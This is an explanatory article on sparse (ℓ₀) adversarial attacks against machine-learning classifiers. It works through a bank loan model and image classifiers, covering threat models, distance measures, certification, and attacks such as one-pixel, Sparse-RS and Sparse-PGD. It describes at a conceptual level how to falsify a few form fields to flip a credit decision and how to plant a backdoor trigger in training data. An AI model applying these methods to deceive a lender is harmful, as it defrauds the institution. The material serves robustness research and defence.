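# Sparse (ℓ₀) adversarial attacks and heterogeneous tabular data

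## Adversarial examples, tabular data and distances between inputs

A sparse adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning model err by changing only a few of its input values. The attacker chooses which values to change and can set them to anything permitted, and the defender does not know the choice in advance. Researchers also call it an ℓ₀ attack (read "ell-zero"), after the measure that counts how many values differ between two inputs. Most research on adversarial attacks has dealt with images, where the values are pixels. Banks and hospitals more often hold tables, with one row per person and columns for different kinds of information, such as income and marital status. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, argue that counting changed values suits such tables particularly well.

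### One loan application, three kinds of attack

A bank might assess loan applications using five columns of data: age, income, employment type, number of earlier loans, and postcode. One applicant's row could be (34; 29,500; temporary contract; 2; 4021). The bank's model is a classifier, a function f that takes a row x and returns one label from a fixed set, here "will repay" or "will default". Each column is a feature, an input variable of the model. The bank trained f with an algorithm that adjusted the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers fitted past applications with known outcomes.

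Suppose this applicant would default, and f correctly returns "will default". The applicant then writes 31,000 in the income field, and f returns "will repay". The applicant's finances have not changed, so the new prediction is wrong and the altered row is an adversarial example. In symbols, the altered row is x′ = x + δ, where δ is the perturbation, and f(x′) ≠ y, where y is the true label.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, adds that an adversarial example resembles the original input, for instance according to some distance. Its glossary entry omits the resemblance, but there is little to study without it. An attacker who may change all five columns can copy the row of a customer with a spotless record, and no model that sees only the row could distinguish the attacker from that customer.

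This applicant carried out an evasion attack, which alters the input at prediction time. A poisoning attack instead alters the training data. For example, somebody with access to the bank's archive could mark defaulted loans from one postcode as repaid, or insert invented customers who live there. The next model the bank trains would then be more likely to approve applicants from that postcode, and the attacker could apply without lying on the form. A backdoor attack alters both the training data and the input. The attacker plants training rows in which an income of exactly 31,337 always goes with "repaid", the model learns the link, and any applicant who states that figure then gets the loan. In the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues, only backdoor attacks require control of both training and test data.

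A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. The two are equivalent when there are only two labels.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the model, including its structure, its parameters and its training data. This makes it possible to compute the gradient, which tells how quickly the model's error grows as each input value moves. The fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest and simplest attacks on neural networks, takes a single step in the harmful direction:

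x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ε is the size of the step. Every feature with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the same ε. This is a problem for data such as loan applications, because there is no small step from "temporary contract" to "permanent contract". Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, call the derivative with respect to a column like contract type arbitrary at best.

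In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the model's answers, which may be confidence scores or just labels. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A program can send that many to an online service, but a person applying for a loan cannot submit nearly that many applications. The applicant could instead train a substitute model on similar data and attack that. The resulting input often deceives the bank's model too, and Mathov and colleagues build their attack on tabular data this way. Grey-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks, because the attacker knows some things about the model, such as its structure, but not others, such as its parameters.

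Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers assume it because a model that withstands an attacker who knows everything about it should also withstand one who knows less.

### Attacking a model and certifying it

Researchers usually report the damage from an attack by comparing two accuracies. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) call them clean accuracy, the share of correct labels on unaltered data, and adversarial accuracy, the share of correct labels after an attack has altered the same rows. If a model gets 830 of 1,000 applications right, and an attack makes 250 of those answers wrong and leaves all the others unchanged, accuracy falls from 83% to 58%. Adversarial accuracy holds only for the attack used and its budget, which is the largest perturbation the threat model allows. The budget is usually written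 as k when it limits the number of features changed and ε when it limits the magnitude of the change.

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) measures how attacks affect models that predict defaults in peer-to-peer lending. It uses the ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 amounts to guessing. The fast gradient sign method, changing only columns that the study treats as alterable, lowered a logistic regression's AUC from 0.904 to 0.862. Projected gradient descent, which repeats the gradient step many times, had the same effect. A form of noise that corrupts values without aiming at any label did about as much harm, leaving the study's three models between 0.855 and 0.864. Either changes to these columns can do little more damage, or the attacks were not very good at finding the most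 damaging changes, and the scores alone don't show which.

A failed attack of any kind proves only that its search found no adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues describe how one group of researchers tailored attacks to existing defences and got past 13 of them.

A certificate is a proof that one prediction stays the same under every attack within a stated budget, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. When the budget is a number of features, the certificate guarantees that the label stays the same whichever ρ columns of the row change, and whatever their new values. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that earlier methods of this kind give the guarantee only with probability at least 1 − α, for a small α that the user chooses, and only against evasion. Their own guarantee is deterministic and also covers changes to training data.

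A successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest number of column changes that flips a label, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If an attack flips the label of a loan application by changing three columns, and a certificate proves that changing any single column can't flip it, then the smallest number is two or three.

### What makes a table heterogeneous

Mathov and colleagues list five properties that set tables apart from images and sound.

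Their list begins with the mixture of types. A nominal column, such as employment type, holds names without an order. Postcode is also nominal, because its digits don't measure a quantity. An ordinal column, such as education level from primary school to doctorate, has an order but no fixed distance between its steps. A real-valued column, such as income, has both. Age in whole years and the number of earlier loans are integers, which *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) treats as a separate type from continuous and categorical features ("categorical" usually covers both nominal and ordinal columns).

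The features in a table can also have different ranges. The number of earlier loans may run from 0 to 10, while income runs into the hundreds of thousands. The pixels of an image share one range, so an attacker can keep an altered image valid by clipping its pixel values to that range. Clipping isn't enough for a table, because it can leave a value that is in range but impossible, such as 2.4 earlier loans.

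Tabular data can also have missing values. An empty field for earlier loans may mean that the applicant had none or that they skipped the question. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same example, fills missing numeric values with the column's median and missing categorical values with the column's most frequent value before training its models.

Some columns are immutable, meaning that the attacker cannot change them in practice. Mathov and colleagues give the examples of a patient's blood type and a person's height, credit history and residential address. By that standard, our applicant can change only income and employment type. Whether a column is immutable depends on the attacker, though. An applicant cannot undo two earlier loans, but a bank employee with write access to the database can delete them from the row. Also, if nobody checks addresses, an applicant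 can enter a false postcode as easily as a false salary.

The last property is dependence between columns. A year of death before the year of birth is impossible even if each year is valid by itself, and a 19-year-old with eleven earlier loans would at least be suspicious. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial models, notes that some loan fields are linked arithmetically. For example, the monthly instalment follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term, so changing one of these values without adjusting another makes the record inconsistent. Images have regularities too, but any grid of permitted pixel values is still an image.

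### Turning columns into numbers

Many models accept only numbers, so the table has to be converted first. The common method for nominal columns is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own position and puts 1 in the position that applies and 0 in the others. If the bank records employment as permanent, temporary, self-employed or unemployed, a temporary contract becomes (0, 1, 0, 0) and a permanent one (1, 0, 0, 0).

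Attacks from image research do not account for these groups and may return (0.3, 0.8, 0, 0), which does not describe any contract. Silva and colleagues therefore accept a group only if exactly one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. An omitted column can produce a group of zeros, but they reject this too because an attack cannot distinguish those zeros from ordinary ones.

Encoding also affects how changes are counted. Adult, a census dataset that appears in much of this research, has 14 columns in the version that He and colleagues use, 8 categorical and 6 numeric. Encoding turns the 8 categorical columns into 99 positions, for a total of 105. A valid change of category always flips two positions, one from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. Counting encoded positions therefore counts each change of category twice, and a limit of one position would forbid such changes altogether. Counting columns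 avoids this and matches what a person filling in the form would regard as one change.

Numeric columns need a different treatment, because their units are so unlike. Standardisation subtracts the column's mean from each value v and divides by the column's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread:

z = (v − mean) / standard deviation

If incomes average 40,000 with a standard deviation of 15,000, standardization turns the applicant's true 29,500 into −0.7 and the stated 31,000 into −0.6, so the lie has a size of 0.1. He et al. instead use min-max scaling, which maps the smallest value in a column to 0 and the largest to 1. If incomes run from 0 to 150,000, the same lie then has a size of 0.01. Any distance that depends on magnitudes therefore depends on how the columns are scaled.

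### Three measures of distance

Let x = (2, 7, 5, 1) and x′ = (5, 7, 1, 1) be two numeric inputs. The perturbation from x to x′ is δ = (3, 0, −4, 0), and there are three common ways to measure its size. The ℓ₂ norm is its straight-line (Euclidean) length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single feature, regardless of sign. The ℓ₀ count is the number of features that change.

| Measure | Formula | For δ = (3, 0, −4, 0) | For 2δ = (6, 0, −8, 0) |
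|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂ norm | √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²) | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 10 |
| ℓ∞ norm | largest \|δᵢ\| | 4 | 8 |
| ℓ₀ count | number of i with δᵢ ≠ 0 | 2 | 2 |

The last column of the table shows why the ℓ₀ count is not a norm, although most papers call it one. A norm measures the length of a vector and obeys three rules: only the zero vector has length zero, the length of the sum of two vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, and multiplying a vector by a number multiplies its length by the absolute value of that number. The count obeys the first two rules but breaks the third, because doubling every change doesn't double the number of changes.

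The name comes from the family that the other two belong to. If we raise the size of each change to a power p and add the results, p = 2 gives the sum under the square root in the ℓ₂ norm. As p shrinks towards 0, every non-zero term approaches 1 while the zeros stay at 0, so the sum approaches the number of non-zero changes. For δ above, p = 0.01 already gives 2.025. The statistician David Donoho wrote "norm" in quotation marks for this case, but many later authors dropped them.

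The number of features that differ between two inputs is still a proper distance. It is called the Hamming distance and has long been used to compare strings of symbols. It depends only on whether two entries are equal, so it applies to contract types as readily as to incomes. Silva and colleagues combine a Euclidean distance for the scaled numeric columns with a Hamming distance for the encoded categories. The Hamming distance does not reflect the size of a change, so overstating an income by 1,500 or by 1,500,000 counts as one changed feature in either case.

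## What a sparse attack is and how it differs from ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ attacks

Hammoudeh and Lowd define sparse attacks as those that "arbitrarily perturb an unknown subset of the features". To put this formally, let d be the number of features and let D be the permitted domain, meaning all the rows or images that the model accepts. An attacker with a budget of k features can turn x into any member of the set

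B₀(x, k) = { x′ in D : x′ᵢ ≠ xᵢ for at most k of the d features }

This set is the ℓ₀ ball of radius k around x. For the loan application with five columns and k = 1, it contains the original row and, for each column, all rows that differ from the original only in that column. With k = 2, it contains all rows that differ only in those two columns, for each of the ten pairs of columns.

The ℓ₀ ball is not convex, so the midpoint of two of its members can lie outside it. Suppose one altered row changes only the income, from 29,500 to 50,500, and another changes only the number of earlier loans, from 2 to 0. The row halfway between them has an income of 40,000 and one earlier loan, so it changes two columns and lies outside the ball for k = 1. An ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ ball always contains the midpoint of any two of its members, and many optimisation methods rely on this convexity.

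A model is robust at x against k changed features if it returns the same label for every member of B₀(x, k).

### Arbitrary values, unknown subset

"Arbitrarily" means that only the domain limits the size of a change. If the bank's form accepts incomes up to 1,000,000, the applicant can enter any income up to that maximum. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024), in *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for $\ell_0$-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, assume no such limit and let each changed feature take any real value, whereas Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, give every feature a lower and an upper bound. This choice can decide whether a defence works. Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, regard an attacker with bounded values as weaker,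 and report that the guarantees of two earlier image defences vanish as the bound loosens. Assuming a bound is harmless for images, because a pixel has a fixed range, but an income has a maximum only if somebody enforces one.

The "subset" can contain up to k features, and the attacker chooses it anew for each input, as Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019), in *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features*, point out. With k = 1, an attacker could overstate the income on one application and delete the earlier loans from the next. This attacker is stronger than somebody who controls one fixed column, such as a supplier of credit scores. The usual measure of failure takes this into account:

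robust error = average over (x, y) of [ 1 if some x′ in B₀(x, k) has f(x′) ≠ y, otherwise 0 ]

The formula also assumes that y remains the true label after the change. This becomes doubtful as k grows. At k = d the ball is the entire domain, so only a model that gives every input the same label is robust. Mesterharm and colleagues accept that some changes alter the true label and that their bounds on the error rate get worse when this happens. They rely on many datasets having redundant features.

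"Unknown" means that the defender doesn't know which features the attacker chose. If the bank knew that an applicant's income was false, it could ignore that column and use a model trained on the other four. Otherwise, it could train five models that each leave out a different column, but if their answers differ, the bank can't tell which one to believe. An empty field is easier to deal with than a false one because the bank can see which field is empty.

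In an earlier model by Globerson and Roweis, described in *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011), the attacker may delete a bounded number of features and picks the most informative ones. Training against this attacker produces classifiers that depend less on a small group of features. Mesterharm and colleagues point out that deleting a feature amounts to setting its value to zero, while an attacker who can write any value can distort the prediction further or hide the change. For example, an applicant who can only set their income to zero gains little.

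Random corruption is milder than a sparse attack, and the gap can be large. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) reviews methods for handling corrupted test data, some designed for the worst case and others for features that disappear at random. If a model with 100 features errs only when one particular feature changes, a fault in a randomly chosen feature causes an error once in 100 cases, but an attacker who can change one feature (k = 1) succeeds every time. A guarantee against sparse attacks therefore also covers accidental faults that affect at most k features. Mesterharm and colleagues consider this the main benefit of their method, and give the example of a self-driving car with a malfunctioning sensor.

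### The largest change to a linear score

A linear model shows exactly how the three budgets differ. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here b is a constant, and the label depends on whether the score s(x) is positive. Suppose it is positive and the attacker wants to push it below zero. A perturbation δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + w_d δ_d, so we need to know how negative this sum can be under each budget.

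An ℓ∞ attacker can move every feature by up to ε. The best strategy is to move each one by the full ε in the direction that lowers the score, which gives a fall of

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

An ℓ₂ attacker can move the input a distance of ε in any direction. The score falls fastest in the direction exactly opposite to the weights, and the fall is

ε · √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

For an ℓ₀ attacker, we first work out how much each feature can lower the score by itself. If feature i can range from aᵢ to bᵢ, this amount is

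cᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − aᵢ) for a positive weight, and cᵢ = |wᵢ|(bᵢ − xᵢ) for a negative one

The effects of the features add up, and changing one feature doesn't restrict what the attacker can do with another. The largest fall is therefore the sum of the k largest cᵢ. Unlike the formulas for ℓ∞ and ℓ₂, this one depends on the current value of each feature and on its range. (The other two formulas assume that the best perturbation stays inside the domain. If it doesn't, they overstate the fall.)

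Suppose a model has four features between 0 and 1, weights (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and b = −1.55. The input (0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5) has a score of 1.0. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 lowers it by 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, and an ℓ₂ attack with ε = 0.3 lowers it by 0.3 × √4.75, or about 0.65, so neither attack changes the label. But an attacker who sets only the first feature to 0 lowers the score by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, which flips the label.

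A second model has a hundred features, each with a weight of 0.1, and b = −4.5. If every feature has the value 0.5, the score is 0.5. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 can change every feature by 0.1, which lowers the score by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0 and flips the label. Setting one feature to 0 lowers the score by only 0.05. Setting five to 0 lowers it by 0.25, which does not change the label, and the attacker would have to set eleven to 0 to flip it.

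| Model | Score | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.1 | ℓ₂ attack, ε = 0.3 | ℓ₀ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 features, one with a large weight | 1.0 | falls by 0.35: safe | falls by 0.65: safe | 1 feature, falls by 1.8: lost |
| 100 features with equal weights | 0.5 | falls by 1.0: lost | falls by 0.30: safe | 5 features, falls by 0.25: safe |

So a guarantee against small changes to every feature doesn't imply a guarantee against large changes to a few features, or vice versa. The same is true for ℓ₂, because the second model fails once ε exceeds 0.5, when each feature moves by only slightly more than 0.05.

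If all features lie between 0 and 1, changing k of them gives a perturbation of ℓ₂ length at most √k, so an ℓ₂ guarantee with ε = √k covers every attack on k features. This doesn't help the first model, because an ℓ₂ attack with ε = 1 could lower its score by 2.18. A sparse budget of fewer than all d features doesn't cover ℓ∞ attacks, since even the smallest ℓ∞ attack can change every feature.

The two examples also suggest that a model withstands sparse attacks better when it spreads its weights evenly. Demontis, Russu and colleagues tested this on spam and malicious PDF files in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017). They trained several support vector machines, a common type of linear classifier, each with a different penalty on its weights. One penalised only the largest weight, which tends to make the weights equal, while another penalised the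 sum of their absolute values, which sets many of them to zero. For spam, the features recorded whether each of 200 terms occurred in an email, and the attacker could add or remove terms. For PDF files, the features counted 114 keywords, and the attacker could only add keywords, because removing them might break the file. On both datasets, the classifier with the penalty on the largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more features.

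The evenness of a model's weights only partly explains its resistance to sparse attacks. Demontis and colleagues measured evenness as the average absolute weight divided by the largest, which gives 0.44 for our first model and 1 for the second. On the PDF data, one classifier resisted attacks better than the standard support vector machine despite having a lower value. They attribute this to the measure allowing for changes in both directions, whereas this attacker could only increase the counts.

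ℓ∞ attacks favour the opposite kind of model. Their effect is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, and *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) shows that minimising the damage from them in a linear model leads to sparse weights, most of them zero. Training a linear model to withstand one of the two attacks can therefore make it more vulnerable to the other.

### Features without limits

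The second model is safe only because its features have a limited range. If they could take any real value, the attacker could set a single one to −1,000 and lower the score by 100.05. On an unbounded domain, every linear model with at least one non-zero weight has no ℓ₀ robustness, because the attacker can produce any score by changing one feature whose weight is non-zero.

Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, study ℓ₀ attacks on data from two equally likely classes, each with a Gaussian distribution. The best classifier is linear when there is no attacker, and often linear against ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ attacks. When the attacker can change one feature, they give the robust error of any linear classifier as 1/2. By their own definition, the error is 1 if any weight is non-zero, because the attacker can make every prediction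 wrong. A classifier that ignores its input has an error of 1/2.

They also write that every piecewise linear classifier fails completely, including neural networks built from ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise). They cite *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019), which describes adversarial examples with few changed features as a natural result of dividing a high-dimensional space into a limited number of regions. Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Two ReLU units can clip a feature to the range from 0 to 1. A network that clips all hundred features this way before adding them up is piecewise linear, but changing five features by any amount can lower its score by at most 0.25. On images, where pixel values are already bounded, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen list a handwritten-digit network for which no one-pixel change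 alters the label on 97 of the 99 test images it classifies correctly.

Delgosha and colleagues propose truncation as a remedy. The model still multiplies each feature by its weight, but discards the k largest and k smallest products before adding up the rest. In the example with a hundred features and k = 5, ninety products of 0.05 remain and add up to 4.5. An attacker who sets five features to −1,000 produces five products of −100. These are now the smallest, so the model discards them and the sum is still 4.5. Beliaev and colleagues use truncation in the first layer of neural networks and combine it with training on adversarial examples.

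Truncation can hurt a model even when nobody attacks it. With k = 1 and the input used above, our first model would discard the product of its most important feature (1.8, compared with 0.3 or less for the others).

### The number of possible choices

Sorting the features by cᵢ is enough to find the best sparse attack on a linear model. This also works for any score that is a sum of one term per feature, but it fails when features interact. Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the income exceeds 30,000 and the contract is permanent. For an applicant who meets neither condition, changing only the income or only the contract does not affect the decision. Both features would therefore rank at the bottom of the list, although changing them together flips the decision.

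Without such a shortcut, one has to consider sets of features, and the number of sets grows quickly with their size. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, which form 306,936 pairs and about 80 million sets of three. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) gives about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five. The attacker also has to choose values for the pixels in each set. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen consider it infeasible to check every set separately once the budget exceeds two pixels, so exact verifiers have to handle many sets at once.

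There is probably no fast way to verify ℓ₀ robustness that works for every model. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) proves that the problem is NP-hard for models that sum the outputs of many decision trees, even under a restriction on the trees meant to make verification easier. (No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.) But ℓ₀ robustness isn't always the harder kind to verify. *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) considers sums of decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. Against ℓ∞ attacks, each feature can be treated separately, whereas exact verification against ℓ₂ attacks is NP-complete because the features share one budget. For ℓ₀ attacks on the same models, sorting the features is enough, since each stump depends on only one of them.

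Tables usually have far fewer features than images. The Adult census data has 14 columns, which form 2,002 possible sets of five, few enough for a computer to go through them all. Each set may still allow many combinations of values.

### ℓ₁ as a convex substitute

Researchers often replace the ℓ₀ count with the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute changes. For the perturbation (3, 0, −4, 0), it is 3 + 4 = 7. The ℓ₁ ball is convex, which makes it much easier to search, and in simple cases the resulting attacks are still sparse. Against a linear score, the best attack within an ℓ₁ limit changes the feature with the largest weight until it reaches the end of its range, then moves on to the next. Demontis and colleagues use the ℓ₁ distance as their definition of a sparse attack for this reason. In their spam data, the ℓ₁ distance equals the ℓ₀ count because each added or removed term changes a value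 by exactly 1. In their PDF data, the two can differ, since adding the same keyword fifty times changes only one feature but gives an ℓ₁ distance of fifty.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen derive the convex hull of an ℓ₀ ball of radius k, which is the smallest convex set that contains the ball. They express each change to a feature as a fraction of the largest change that the domain permits in that direction. For example, if a feature with a range from −1 to 1 drops from 0.7 to 0.3, the fraction is 0.4/1.7, or about 0.235. The convex hull consists of all inputs in the domain for which these fractions add up to at most k. Apart from the scaling, this limit on the sum describes an ℓ₁ ball.

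A linear score has the same minimum and maximum over the convex hull as over the ℓ₀ ball. In the example with a hundred features, if every feature moves 5% of the way to 0, the fractions add up to 5 and the score falls by 0.25, just as it does when five features move all the way. A neural network may react very differently to these two changes. If its label stays the same throughout the hull, it is also safe against sparse attacks. If the label changes somewhere in the hull, the input responsible may differ from the original in all hundred features, which a sparse attack could not produce.

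Both parts of the condition, the range limits and the scaled ℓ₁ ball, matter. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen give the example of the score 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ at the point (−0.3, 0, 0.65), where its value is 3.95. Each feature ranges from −1 to 1, and the attacker may change two. Changing y₁, y₂ and y₃ can lower the score by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55 respectively, so the attacker does best by changing y₂ and y₃, which gives a true minimum of 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. The range limits alone give −12, because they let the attacker change all three features. The scaled ℓ₁ ball alone gives −19.15, because it lets the attacker move y₃ twice the distance to its lower limit, to −2.65.

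The scaled ℓ₁ ball gives this poor bound even though, when there are many features, its volume is almost the same as the hull's.

An ℓ₁ attack on an image classifier can succeed without being sparse. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the ℓ₁ budget fixed and capped the change to any single value. They ran three attacks on six combinations of dataset and classifier, and looked for the tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of each attack's original success. In all 18 cases, this cap was between 2/255 and 32/255 of the full range. On the smaller images, the ℓ₁ budget was 4, enough to move four values across their entire range. With a cap of 2/255, an attacker has to change at least 510 values to use the whole budget.

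In two cases the success rate rose under the cap, from 97.4% to 98.3% and from 63.5% to 67.3%. Since every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, the original attacks must have missed some perturbations that work. Results varied more for adversarially trained models, so no single cap suits them all. Still, the experiment shows that an ℓ₁ attack can succeed without being sparse, and its success rate doesn't measure how well the same model would withstand a few large changes.

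Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, question the strict ℓ₀ count. They argue that tiny changes to an image are invisible and so should barely affect a measure of sparsity. One measure they use, the Hoyer measure, is 1 if only one value changes and 0 if all values change equally. For the perturbation (3, 0, −4, 0) it is 0.60. If the two zeros become 0.01, the ℓ₀ count doubles from 2 to 4 but the Hoyer measure barely changes. By such measures, values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best balance between sparse and smooth perturbations, and both ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ were usually worse. This finding is about how perturbations look, so it doesn't help somebody who needs to know how many fields of a form an attacker has to falsify.

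### What counts as one feature

The number of changes in a sparse attack depends on what counts as one feature. A pixel in a colour image has three values, one each for red, green and blue. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen let an attacker change all three and count this as one change, as do Deng and colleagues. Shirian and colleagues count each colour value separately towards their cap. A 32 × 32 colour image therefore has 1,024 features by the first method and 3,072 by the second.

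Robustness to changes in any three features is a much stronger guarantee if the features are pixels than if they are colour values. Changing three colour values affects at most three pixels, so a guarantee for three pixels also covers any three colour values. But a guarantee for three colour values covers only one pixel, because changing one pixel can change all three of its values.

For tables, an attack's size can be measured by counting either the columns it changes or the positions it changes in the one-hot encoded row, where each change of category alters two positions. A guarantee for four positions therefore covers changes to four numeric columns, two categorical columns, or one categorical and two numeric columns. What it covers would also change if the bank stored the type of contract as a single number from 1 to 4, although the applicant's options would be the same. A guarantee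 stated in columns doesn't depend on the encoding. Counting columns also leaves fewer cases to check, since Adult has 2,002 sets of five columns but about 97 million sets of five from its 105 encoded positions.

A categorical column, like a colour pixel, is one feature made up of several numbers, but the three colours of a pixel can vary independently, while a one-hot group must contain exactly one 1. Suppose a linear score for default gives permanent contracts a weight of −0.6, temporary ones 0.3, self-employment −0.2 and unemployment 0.9. An applicant with a temporary contract can lower the score by at most 0.9, by claiming a permanent one. Adding up the best change in each position, as one would for a pixel, gives 1.1, but the applicant would have to be both permanently employed and self-employed. Computing cᵢ correctly therefore requires comparing the categories one at a time.

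## Sparse attacks on images: pixels and patches

Most research on adversarial images limits the size of each change and lets the attacker alter every pixel. One reason is that people see nothing unusual if the changes are small enough. Adding 8/255 of the full range to a pixel makes it slightly brighter, and because all pixels share one scale, a single limit ε has the same meaning everywhere in the image. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, also cite the convexity of ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ balls as a reason.

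*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can often see the result when an attack minimises only the number of changed pixels and not the size of the changes. Visibility can also depend on how many pixels change. In the examples that accompany *SparseFool* (2018), the noise is imperceptible or negligible at the sparsest levels but can become quite visible as more pixels change.

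The attacker preserves the content of the image. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) accept that sparse changes are visible but argue that they leave the meaning intact. A photograph of a dog with fifty bright dots is still a photograph of a dog, so a classifier that now labels it "teapot" is wrong. In *SegPAR*, Song, Go and colleagues (2026) give dead pixels in a camera sensor and stickers on road signs as examples of visible changes outside the laboratory. A driver may notice the sticker and still read the sign correctly.

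An attacker can also limit both the number of pixels changed and the size of each change, but an attack on fewer pixels needs larger changes to be as effective. Zhong and Liu tested this on a network with 83.0% accuracy on its test photographs. Changing 1,747 pixels in the shape of a letter A by at most 8/255 each reduced accuracy to 2.0%. With the same limit, changing a circle of 208 pixels reduced it only to 44.2%. Raising the limit to 64/255 for the circle reduced accuracy to 8.8%.

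### From saliency maps to random search

A sparse attack has to choose which pixels to change and what values to give them. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, an early method, estimates how strongly each input value affects the attacker's target label, then changes the most influential values. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ₀ attack also uses gradients. According to Zhong and Liu, it multiplies each change by its gradient and compares the absolute values to decide which changes to keep.

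In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Su, Vargas and Sakurai changed only one pixel, the sparsest possible change to an image. Their attack needs only the model's confidence scores. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the search starts with 400 candidates, each specifying a pixel's two coordinates and three colour values. An evolutionary algorithm then combines candidates into new ones and keeps those that are more effective.

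With one-pixel attacks, Su and colleagues could change the predicted label of 68.36% of the test images in one version of CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes. The rate was 16.04% on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. The CIFAR-10 rate depends heavily on the test set. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) lists success rates between 63.53% and 71.66% for three networks on the version Su and colleagues used, which comes from the competition website Kaggle, but only 22.60% to 35.20% on the original CIFAR-10. According to *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may withstand one-pixel attacks, and vice versa.

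SparseFool uses geometry instead of evolutionary search. It treats the boundary between two labels as flat near the image and uses the ℓ₁ norm to find a sparse perturbation that crosses it. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, SparseFool changed 2.9 times fewer values than the saliency-map attack and ran 4.7 times faster. On ImageNet it changed 0.21% of the pixels on average, which would be about 105 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. Changing the same number of values at random fooled the networks far less often, so the choice of location matters. But SparseFool doesn't enforce a fixed budget, and Zhong and Liu report that cutting its perturbations down to k pixels drastically lowers its success rate.

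Sparse-RS enforces the budget from the start. It picks k pixels at random and gives each an extreme colour, with each of red, green and blue set to either zero or its maximum. At each step it exchanges some of the chosen pixels for others with new random colours, and queries the model. It keeps the exchange only if it reduces the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The attack succeeds once the margin is negative. The number of exchanged pixels decreases over time, so the search moves from large changes to small corrections.

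Croce and colleagues let this search change 50 of the 50,176 pixels in each ImageNet photograph, with at most 10,000 queries. One network then mislabelled 98.2% of the images and another 95.8%. PGD₀, the best white-box attack that also limited the number of changed pixels, reached 87.0% and 81.2%, even though it used the gradients. PGD₀ takes a gradient step in all pixels and then keeps the changes in only k of them. This can discard most of the step, so the attack easily gets stuck.

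### One iteration of Sparse-PGD

Sparse-PGD makes better use of the gradient by separating the two choices. It writes the perturbation as

δ = p ⊙ m

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The magnitude tensor p holds a proposed change for every pixel, including pixels that the attack isn't currently changing. The mask m has a 1 for each of the k chosen pixels and a 0 for all others. In a colour image, p has three values per pixel and m has one, so altering all three colours costs one unit of the budget.

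A mask m of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, because its entries can't change by small amounts. The attack therefore keeps a continuous mask m̃, which gives every pixel a score, and derives m from it. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) first maps the scores to values between 0 and 1. The projection then sets the k largest values to 1 and the rest to 0.

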